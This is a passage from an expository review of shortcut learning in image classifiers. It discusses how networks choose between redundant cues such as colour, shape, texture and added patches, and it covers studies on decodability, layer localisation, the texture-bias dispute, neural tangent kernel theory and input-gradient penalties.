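Ranking the cues by parameter count gives the same order as the networks' preferences, but the count is only a rough proxy. It ignores how precisely each weight has to be set, and it depends on the architecture, so the relative difficulty of shape and size might be different for a fully connected network. The first three figures increase about fourfold at each step, as expected from doubling the width, so the sizes tested were far apart. Even the largest network couldn't learn the orientation labels to the required standard, so orientation may never have been a realistic alternative to colour for a network of this size.

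The last column of the table comes from a test of *basins of attraction*, the regions of weight space from which training leads to a given kind of solution. Ordinary training on the diagonal data would nearly always produce a network that follows colour, so Scimeca and colleagues got networks that follow the other cues by training on all the combinations, labelled by the cue they wanted. They then shifted each network's weights by a random amount, trained it on the diagonal data for 50 passes, and checked whether it still followed its original cue. A cue has a larger basin if networks still follow it after larger shifts.

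Networks that started with colour went back to colour even after large shifts. Those that started with shape, size or orientation gradually moved to colour as the shifts grew. On UTKFace, the basins followed the preference order of ethnicity, gender, age. However, the retrained networks didn't settle on a clear cue within the 50 passes.

In the drawings, however, shape had a larger basin than size, although the networks preferred size to shape. If basin size alone determined the preference, the networks would have preferred shape. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the test measures only the distance from a single solution to the edge of its region, while size could have many small regions and shape a few large ones. Distance is also a poor guide to volume in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a slightly wider region can have an enormously larger volume.

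In a third test, Scimeca and colleagues took two networks that followed different cues and connected them with a curve through weight space along which the loss on the diagonal data stayed near zero. The network's cue usually changed once along the curve, and quickly. The network followed colour along most of the curve between colour and orientation, and ethnicity along the longer part of the curve between ethnicity and gender. A single curve is weak evidence about the size of the whole region of weight space for each cue, but the curves do show that a network can change from one cue to another with almost no change in its training loss.

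Shah and colleagues attributed the same kind of preference to the network learning the simple cue first during training. This is compatible with the explanation based on how common each solution is among the possible weights, but that explanation can't fully account for the preference. Vasudeva and colleagues found that switching to Adam weakened the preference for a simple cue, even though the set of possible weights doesn't depend on the optimiser.

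### What can be read from inside the network

Scimeca and colleagues measured which cue determines a network's answers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied which cues a network represents, measuring how well each cue could be decoded from the network's activations.

Each image in Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Each combination has 100 versions, for a total of 100,000 images, with the shape placed at random and tilted by up to 45 degrees. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images with seven classes. In the experiments with redundant cues, either shape and colour or shape and texture always matched the label, and the remaining cue was unrelated to the label.

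They then froze the network and trained linear decoders on the activations of individual layers. A linear decoder computes one weighted sum of the activations for each value a cue can take, and picks the value with the largest sum. The cues in the images for this step were uncorrelated, so that a decoder for shape could not score well by using colour information. Chance accuracy was one in seven, or 14.3%.

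When shape and colour were redundant, the decoders could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to read than texture. Both architectures gave the same results. Hermann and Lampinen didn't pair colour with texture, so the overall order (colour, then shape, then texture) is inferred from these two comparisons.

The same order appeared before training. An untrained network's random filters preserve much of the information in an image, and a linear decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Shape was harder to decode, and texture harder still. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that decoding from an untrained network is a way to predict, with little computation, which cue a trained one will favour. Two rankings of three cues would match by chance one time in six, so the agreement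 is encouraging but not conclusive.

Training also made the losing cue harder to decode than it had been before training, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly. When shape and colour were redundant, decoding accuracy for shape fell below its untrained level in two layers of AlexNet and in the final features of ResNet-50. The same happened to texture in AlexNet's last convolutional layer when texture and shape were redundant.

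### Representing a cue and using it

For the Trifeature networks with redundant cues, Hermann and Lampinen reported how well decoders could read each cue, but not how the networks classified conflict images. They measured both decodability and use in a separate experiment, in which each example was a list of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy cue, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the second half contained a hard cue, which depends on whether two of the numbers differ. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of examples, while the easy cue's match rate varied from 50% to 100%. They measured use by cue randomisation.

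When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard cue, which matched the label more often. The small training set of 256 examples may help to explain this. In the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a more accurate cue is favoured only if it saves more bits in describing errors than its added complexity requires. Here the hard cue would save only about 65 bits, and describing a network that computes it could easily take more than that.

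Decoders could recover the easy cue fairly accurately even when it had no relation to the label, but they could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. Decoding is therefore much weaker evidence that the network uses a cue when that cue is easy to extract, since the information may pass through the network unused.

The opposite error is also possible, because a cue can affect the output but leave only a faint trace in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks reported both with perfect accuracy on new examples, so they must have used both features.

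The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network of this kind, the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the two main directions of variation shows two clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. A researcher who saw only that plot could conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

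Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with a different pattern of activity. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the inputs relevant to it, the gap disappeared.

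Lampinen and colleagues recommend treating a pattern of activity as a representation of something only if that information can be reliably decoded from it and changing the activity changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. Cue randomisation also tests whether an intervention changes behaviour, but it changes the image instead of the activity inside the network.

### Which layers are responsible

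If shortcuts arose in one part of a network, retraining only that part might prevent them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether they do, using three kinds of shortcut. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, placed birds on backgrounds that matched their type, and selected celebrity photographs so that gender predicted hair colour. In the main experiments the shortcut was available in more than 99% of training images, so it was nearly a redundant cue.

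The researchers divided each of four architectures into six blocks of layers and trained pairs of networks side by side. One network trained on clean images, in which the extra cue was random. The other shared the first network's early blocks but trained its later blocks on images with the shortcut. They also reversed the setup, combining early blocks from a shortcut-trained network with later blocks trained on clean images. Comparing the errors on clean test images shows how much each block contributes.

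With a strongly visible digit in the corner as the shortcut, the error rate of VGG-11, an older convolutional network, rose from 7.2% to 52.4%. No single block could account for the whole increase in any network.

Training only a new final layer on clean images, on top of five blocks from a shortcut-trained network, removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error across all three datasets and all four architectures. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept most of the information about the intended cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe the process as "forgetting" this cue, mostly in the deep layers, but much of it was a failure to use information that was still available.

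The reverse experiment gave almost the opposite result for the digits and the birds. A final layer trained on shortcut images, on top of blocks from a network trained on clean images, made almost no extra errors. The final layer comes to depend on the shortcut only if the earlier blocks make it easy to read.

The blocks that do this vary with the shortcut. For the digit in the corner, the second and third blocks of a vision transformer contributed about 80% of the effect, while in the three convolutional networks the fourth block contributed most. For gender and hair colour, the fifth block contributed about 60% in every architecture. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that retrain particular layers need to be chosen separately for each dataset and architecture.

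### Whether early training has a lasting effect

If networks prefer whatever they learn first, making a shortcut unreliable at the start of training might keep them from relying on it later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* reports a June 2026 test of this idea. The researchers added a texture to each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often it matched the object's class during early training. They then continued training on images whose texture predicted the class much more reliably.

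Before this second stage, the networks' accuracy on conflict images depended on how often the texture had matched the class in early training. At a match rate of 10%, which is chance with ten classes, they identified the object correctly in 30.5% of these images. At 75%, they did so in 8.8%. Both figures are averages over two architectures and three seeds.

Most of the benefit disappeared after one pass through the second set of images, as the 30.5% fell to 4.7%. After 48 passes, every group of networks followed the texture on every conflict image. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, some of the benefit survived the first pass. A small convolutional network that had started with a 25% match rate still got 63.3% of conflict images right. Shah and colleagues' slab networks had the same weakness when a linear cue became available later.

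Lowering the quality of the early images while leaving the texture predictive didn't help at all, since the texture could still be a perfectly reliable shortcut in a degraded image. Those networks got none of the conflict images right, even before the second stage.

### The dispute over texture

Texture came last in the Trifeature ranking, which seems to contradict a well-known 2019 claim by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues that convolutional networks are biased towards it. They used software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 conflict images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of a different one. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually named the object that supplied the texture, while people usually named the one that supplied the shape.

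Several researchers have since criticised the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that one cue often overwhelms the other. In an image combining a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, for example, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When they asked people to name the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

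Kim and colleagues also object to the usual score, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images, but 0.49, or almost none, on new images designed to present each cue clearly and in isolation. A network could recognise both cues equally well in isolation and still classify by texture when they conflict, so the lower figure doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong.

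Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise different problems with the conflict test. The texture in the original images covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more area than the shape. People in the 2019 study chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with one that weakens a single cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy remains.

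They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. To disrupt shape, they cut the photographs into tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall outline, which they call global shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts, or local shape. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

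| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer trained on images and captions (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training.

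The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the alterations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that doesn't involve a neural network, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They defined the damage done by an alteration as 1 − J(altered) / J(clean), so 0 means the categories are as distinct as before. They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which weakens shape,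 at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

Matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the tile shuffle with warping and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur. At their example settings, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy when blurred and 72% when warped. Blur also softens edges, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. The damage score may also partly reflect details of the 800 test pictures, because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to those same pictures.

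As Jiang and colleagues point out, a conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two disagree, while a suppression test measures how much it needs each cue in ordinary pictures. A network could need local shape for most photographs and still follow texture in an image where texture fills the frame. None of these results contradicts the Trifeature ranking either, because texture and shape are not equally predictive or equally easy to see in real photographs.

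The training data also affects which cue matters most. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests with ResNet50 networks trained from scratch on medical and satellite images. Removing colour did the most harm on most of the medical datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which are greyscale. The satellite networks depended more on texture than the others, probably because fields and residential areas have distinctive surface patterns but no characteristic outline.

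## Cues that are larger, repeated or added to the image

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested how much the texture's larger area mattered in the 2019 conflict images by making the background of each image white. Among the images it classified by either cue, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the texture in 78.6% with the original backgrounds, 33.7% with white backgrounds, and 12.3% with white backgrounds and objects half the size. The network was the same throughout, so its apparent preference depended heavily on how much of the picture each cue filled.

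Size may therefore contribute to a cue's availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which they could vary a cue's availability separately from its *predictivity*, their term for cue precision.

### Two cues with separate controls

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the "core" cue, which the researchers treat as the intended one. They come from normal distributions with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c. The best guess of y from one number alone is that number's sign, so the number's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches y. A μ of 1.28 gives a ρ of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives a ρ of 0.85.

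The network receives a list of 100 numbers that combines the two cues:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the *amplification* factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but doesn't change how well it predicts the label.

Amplification includes both increasing a cue's magnitude and repeating the cue. A cue with the value z in one pixel adds a vector of length |z| to the input. If m pixels all hold the value z, the length is √(mz²) = √m |z|. Copying a cue into 16 pixels therefore makes its vector four times as long, as does multiplying the value in a single pixel by four. The copies always have the same value, so together they predict the label no better than one copy does.

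Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on 900 inputs from an even grid of z_s and z_c values, including many where the two signs disagree. They compared the network's answers, ŷ, with the sign of each cue over all n inputs:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

With the answers coded as 0 and 1, a network scores 1 if it follows only the shortcut, −1 if it follows only the core cue, and 0 if it weighs them equally.

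Some reliance on the shortcut may be correct, because it can carry information that the core cue lacks. The researchers therefore subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

In the experiments, the cues had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core cue 0.9, the best classifier gives the core cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. If both have the same predictivity, it weights them equally.

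Even the core cue is wrong for a tenth of the examples, so neither cue is sufficient, and the data determine how much weight each should get. If the cues were redundant, the data would not determine these weights, so there would be no single best classifier to compare the network with.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, fully connected ReLU networks relied more on the amplified cue. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core cue. One such network had a bias of 0.53. Some of the experiments used a large amplification ratio of 64, which by the square-root rule corresponds to a 64-by-64 patch against a single pixel.

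At that ratio, with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with the number of layers. With equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a clear bias, while otherwise identical linear networks had much less. These figures are averages over 10 runs, so the bias could have been strong in some runs and weak in others.

Hermann and colleagues then represented z_s as the colour of a circle and z_c as the colour of a square, with both shapes placed at random in an image. ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle's area increased from one to five times the square's. When the circle was four times as large, the bias remained even if its colour was the less predictive cue. The researchers treated the fourfold area as an amplification ratio of 4, though it only doubles the length of the cue's vector. The effect in images therefore appeared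 at much smaller ratios than those in some of the vector experiments.

Wolff and Wolff had found a similar effect with cues that were fully redundant. They used ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class always showed the same two features side by side. They trained ResNet-18 on these classes and tested it on combinations that pointed to two different classes. Averaged over five runs, the network was biased towards features that covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the bias reversed.

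Wolff and Wolff found no general preference for colour, shape or texture once they had matched the pixel counts. Scimeca and colleagues found a strong preference for colour, but in their drawings colour and shape belonged to the same object. Every pixel of the object showed its colour, whereas its shape depended on where the edges were. Wolff and Wolff matched pixel counts between two separate objects, so their result doesn't show which property of a single object is more available.

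Besides size, colour also influenced the network in Wolff and Wolff's experiment. Its preference for a blue circle fell as they let the circle's hue vary more and as they made its colour more like that of a green circle in another class.

Hermann and colleagues tested more natural pictures with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied how often the background matched it. ResNet-18 used the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Accuracy on conflict images improved when the training images had larger birds, backgrounds with missing pieces, or grey backgrounds. Enlarging the bird also covers more of the background, so that result can't show which of the two changes matters. Removing pieces of the background leaves the bird unchanged, so that result is better evidence that the background's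 availability matters.

### The kernel argument

A training step on one image also changes a network's output on other images. The *neural tangent kernel* describes this effect for every pair of inputs. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can work out in advance the order in which the network will learn different patterns. These patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and with squared-error loss, the remaining error in that pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first.

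Amplifying a cue speeds up learning because a longer input vector has a larger effect on the output. If a cue appears in m pixels, a training step changes m weights, and all of those changes add to the score, so the cue's contribution grows m times as fast as it would from one pixel.

Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to analyse networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU networks, their formula compares the product αμ for the two cues. If the cues have equal μ, the network is always biased towards the more amplified one. If one cue has a μ of 1.04 and the other 1.28, the network favours the first once that cue's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

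The result gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The derivation approximates the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic one and assumes that the examples in each class are almost identical. If they are, either cue separates the classes almost perfectly, whatever its μ, so the theorem may describe redundant cues better than cues with different predictivities.

Hermann and colleagues prove that the bias is zero for linear networks, but their measure captures only changes in the form of the learned function when a cue is rescaled, not changes in the function's overall size. A linear network in their analysis has just one eigenfunction, so rescaling can change only the size. That eigenfunction already gives the more amplified cue more influence.

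A linear network can favor one of two exactly redundant cues because it covers more pixels. Suppose cue A appears in m pixels and cue B in one, every cue pixel equals the label (+1 or −1) in every training image, and all the weights start at zero. Each weight gets the same gradient, so all m + 1 weights remain equal. On a conflict image, where the cues disagree, A adds m equal contributions to the score and B adds one of the same size in the opposite direction, so the network follows A if m is greater than one.

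The linear networks in the experiments had little bias because their cues were wrong on different examples. Minimising errors therefore required a particular balance between the cues, and a network could offset a tenfold amplification by making the corresponding weight ten times smaller. When cues are redundant, the network doesn't need a particular balance to minimise its errors.

Linear networks can also favour a shortcut because most training examples contain it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, model the data as large clusters of images where the shortcut matches the label and small clusters of exceptions. They prove that patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

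These patterns can also have more influence at the end of training. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the magnitude

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within the clusters. For a distance of 1 and a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. If the variance is zero, both get a weight of 1. The advantage of the larger cluster at the end of training therefore depends on how spread out the examples are.

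This explains a preference for common but imperfect shortcuts. It doesn't directly cover redundant cues, because training data with redundant cues contain no exceptions to form the smaller clusters.

Lim and colleagues also define availability for real networks, as how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. When they enlarged a patch in the corner of handwritten digit images from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its availability increased with its size. In photographs of birds and faces, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. However, the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels based on the trained networks' predictions, so this is not an independent test of whether availability can predict a network's choice.

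Pretraining can reverse which cue a network relies on more. On pictures of cats and dogs whose colour usually matched the label, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour. One already trained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. Availability therefore depends on the network's starting weights as well as the image. Li and colleagues point out that a theory with a fixed kernel also leaves out how ordinary networks change their features during training.

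### What happens with two exact copies

Amplification can't explain a preference between two exact copies of a cue, such as the matching left and right patches in the earlier example. Whether a network can treat the two copies differently depends on its architecture.

Ordinary training on exact copies doesn't push a fully connected network towards a rule that uses only the left patch, although the network can represent one because it has separate weights for each pixel. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value multiplied by an error signal from the unit that the weight feeds. Matching pixels in the two copies have the same value in every training image, so their weights to any given unit change by the same amount at every step. The difference between those weights stays at its random starting value, or shrinks if training penalises large weights. If the network relies more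 on one copy, that must come from the starting weights, which depend on the seed.

A tiny difference between the weights on two copies of a cue can look like complete reliance on one copy. Suppose a network computes one weighted sum, with red as +1 and blue as −1. Its weights for the left and right patches start at 0.01 and −0.01, and training adds 5 to both. When the patches match, the score is 10 or −10. When they conflict, it is 0.02 or −0.02, always with the sign of the left patch. Cue randomisation would make this look like a left-only network, although it uses the two patches almost equally. The size of the scores would reveal that near-equal use, as it would in the earlier example of a digit and a photograph.

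A convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches. If it then averages the responses over all positions, and no filter covers both patches or reaches the edge of the image, swapping the patches leaves the averages unchanged. The network must therefore give the same answer whether red is on the left and blue on the right, or the reverse. That answer matches the left patch in one case and the right patch in the other. If the two kinds of conflict image are equally common, the network's answer matches each patch half of the time, whatever the random seed.

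Real convolutional networks don't fully meet these conditions, because the edges of an image can reveal position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter to tell whether an identical patch was in the top left or bottom right. The network classified every image correctly, even though its final step kept only the strongest response from anywhere in the image, which should have discarded the position. A filter can do this by producing its response at a point some distance from the patch, so that the response falls outside the image for one location but not the other. The effect reaches further in deeper networks, and ResNet-18 could identify the location even with a 128-pixel border around the images.

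Averaging the responses doesn't necessarily remove position either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 that ended with this step to predict where a small photograph lay on a 7 × 7 grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. Different output channels were active for different positions, and accuracy fell to 21.4% in a version that shuffled the channels. Both experiments trained the networks to predict position, so they show that a convolutional network can distinguish two copies of a cue, but not that it will do so when the colour of either copy is enough to classify the image.

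A vision transformer also processes all its image patches with the same weights, but it normally adds a code for each patch's position, which lets it distinguish the copies. Without these codes, it can't tell them apart if they all line up with its patch grid in the same way.

No published experiment seems to train networks on two exact copies of a cue and then make the copies disagree, so the predictions above are untested in image classifiers. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues come fairly close in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They put two handwritten digits side by side, but the right digit was brighter, and the two disagreed in 2.5% of the training images.

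Other studies repeated objects only when testing networks. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) generated abstract images, many with repeated elements, that a network classified with high confidence. Removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the copies added evidence. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) copied an object to another place in the same photograph and ran an object detector on the result. The detector sometimes changed its labels, for example identifying a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. The copy also changed the surroundings and covered parts of other objects, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

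### Patches whose position gives the class

Adding a cue to ordinary images tests whether networks will use it instead of the objects already there. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a white 4 × 4 patch in every training image, at a different location for each class, so the patch's location and the object were redundant cues. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each of four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs), then compared accuracy on test images with and without the patches.

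All three types of network were almost perfect with the patches and much worse without them. The gap was largest for the vision transformer and smallest for the convolutional network, and it grew with longer training. The convolutional network's advantage makes sense, because shared filters make absolute position harder to use. The patch covers only 16 pixels, less than 3% of even the smallest images, so a shortcut can work without covering a large area. The patch always looks the same and stays in the same position within each class, while the objects vary in both appearance and position.

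The gap is an imperfect measure of reliance. Leaving out the patch, like blanking out a cue, can hide some of the reliance of a network that uses both the patch and the object. A large gap could also mean that the network is poor at recognising the objects in the first place. Suhail and Sethi don't report how well the same networks do when trained without patches, so the ranking of architectures may partly reflect differences in how well they recognise objects. Conflict images, with the patch moved to another class's location, would test reliance more directly.

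*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) reports results for a similar cue, a dot added to CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy on clean images was 75% after training without the dot, 28.5% when the dot's colour gave the class, and 41.9% when its location did.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with conflict images, in which researchers added a coloured patch to the corner of some training images of dogs and then to test images of ships. As the share of training dog images with the patch increased, accuracy fell both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. The network had learned to associate the patch with dogs, and was less likely to label an image "dog" when the patch was missing.

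In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) extended the patch experiments to cues that depend on brightness. They report that vision transformers without position codes made almost no use of the objects when a shortcut was available. Those transformers have little information about a patch's location, so this result probably comes mainly from the brightness cue.

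### The learning rate

Suhail and Sethi found that a large learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step, increased reliance on the patch. But Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts across a wide range of datasets and architectures.

The difference may come from whether the training data contain conflict images. Barsbey and colleagues always included some, up to 10% in their artificial datasets. They argue that a large learning rate quickly makes the network more confident, so the images on which the shortcut fails produce very large losses. Suppose the shortcut gives the wrong answer for one image in 40. If the network's score for its chosen label is 1, that image accounts for about 10% of the total cross-entropy loss. If the score is 5, it accounts for about 95%, so training concentrates on that image.

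In Suhail and Sethi's data, the patch always indicated the correct class, so relying on it caused no mistakes for training to correct. This would explain why large learning rates didn't help, but not why they made the problem worse. A direct test would use the same images and networks and vary only the learning rate and the share of conflict images.

Li and colleagues reach a related conclusion about batch size. In their theory, they assume that a network has already formed separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature. They predict that training on all the data at once mainly develops the shortcut part, while the random variation between small batches favours the core part. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias.

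### Reconstructing images from a trained classifier

Suhail and Sethi also looked for the patch in images reconstructed from the trained networks. Their method, *network inversion*, searches for inputs that make a classifier give a chosen label. They had described it in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024).

The method first fixes the classifier's weights. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers and a code for the desired class into an image. The classifier labels this image, and training adjusts the generator until the label matches the code. Other loss terms push the generator to vary its images, since it could otherwise get matching labels by producing the same image for each class every time.

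Many images that produce the right label look nothing like the training data, so the researchers add terms based on how classifiers usually respond to images they were trained on. The classifier should be confident about the image and give it the same label after a small alteration. The image should also produce only a small gradient for the classifier's weights, because training has already reduced the loss on similar images. Other terms favour smooth images with valid pixel values.

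The reconstructions from the convolutional networks contained recognisable parts of the objects. Those from the fully connected networks mixed object features with traces of the patch, and those from the vision transformers were heavily distorted and dominated by the patch. The accuracy gaps follow the same order.

A patch that appears in the right place for its class is good evidence that the classifier responds to it, because the terms for smoothness and valid pixel values contain no information about its location. A missing patch is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores it, because many different images can produce the same label, and the generator may find one that uses the object even if the classifier would follow the patch when the two conflict. Blurry or distorted objects are also hard to interpret, since some architectures are harder to invert than others. Suhail and Sethi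 expect reconstruction to be easier from fully connected layers than from convolutional ones.

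## Four-part collages and training networks to use ignored regions

Cue randomisation and network inversion both examine a network after training. If a network ignores a cue, researchers can also change the training to try to get a second network to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed an early method for this and tested it on tiny artificial images with two redundant cues.

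### Corner pixels and top-row pixels

Each image has 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels match and the middle three pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image using either rule alone.

Ross and colleagues trained a fully connected network from several random starting points, and it learned the corner rule each time. That rule may be easier to learn because the four corners can match in colour in only four ways, whereas three pixels can all have different colours in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways.

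They identified the rule from the network's *input gradient*, which measures how quickly the output changes as each pixel's value changes. In these networks, the large gradients were in the corners.

To make a network use the top row instead, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × g_nd)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g_nd is the gradient of the summed log class probabilities with respect to input d of image n. A_nd is 1 if the network should not use that input and 0 if it may. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. A network that relies on a marked pixel has a large gradient there, which raises its loss. It can lower the loss by learning a rule that uses other pixels.

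The network learned the top-row rule when the corners were marked. Marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, was enough. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. The network used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of penalty strengths.

This requires someone to decide which pixels to mark. Ross and colleagues also proposed *find-another-explanation*, which marks them automatically. It first trains a network with nothing marked. For each training image, it then marks every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest. It trains a second network from scratch with a penalty on those inputs, adds that network's most important inputs to the marked set, trains a third network, and so on.

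On the 5 × 5 images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, and its large gradients were scattered over the image. We would expect this if the images contain only two useful rules and the penalty has blocked both.

However, the low accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because a strong enough penalty can outweigh the classification loss and reduce any network to guessing. The researchers used a λ₁ of 1,000 for the second network and 1,000,000 for the third. They acknowledge this problem and put more weight on the gradients no longer revealing new rules. Applying the same penalty only to irrelevant pixels would be a useful control. If the network could still learn the corner rule, the penalty's strength alone would not explain the third network's failure.

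### Grey squares added to digits

Ross and colleagues next added a 4 × 4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST digit image. In training, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random.

The network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. It scored 96% on test digits when trained and tested without squares. A network that used only the square's shade would get about 10% of the test images right, so this one evidently used both the square and the digit. Ross and colleagues suggest that the square didn't dominate completely because its rule is not especially simple and the digits are not especially complex.

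Marking the squares as off limits restored accuracy to its level on ordinary digits. Find-another-explanation also restored it, without anyone marking the squares, and needed only one additional network. Some later networks in the sequence used the squares again.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a problem that may explain this. As the procedure marks more inputs, the penalty eventually applies to nearly all of them and no longer steers the network towards any particular cue.

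This can happen after training a single network. Suppose each example is a point on a plane, with one class in the top right quarter and the other in the bottom left. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, but an ordinary network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both coordinates then have large gradients, so the procedure marks both and can't find the two simpler rules that each use one coordinate.

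Ross solved this by training two networks at the same time, with a penalty on the squared cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. One network learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one.

### Four pictures with the same label

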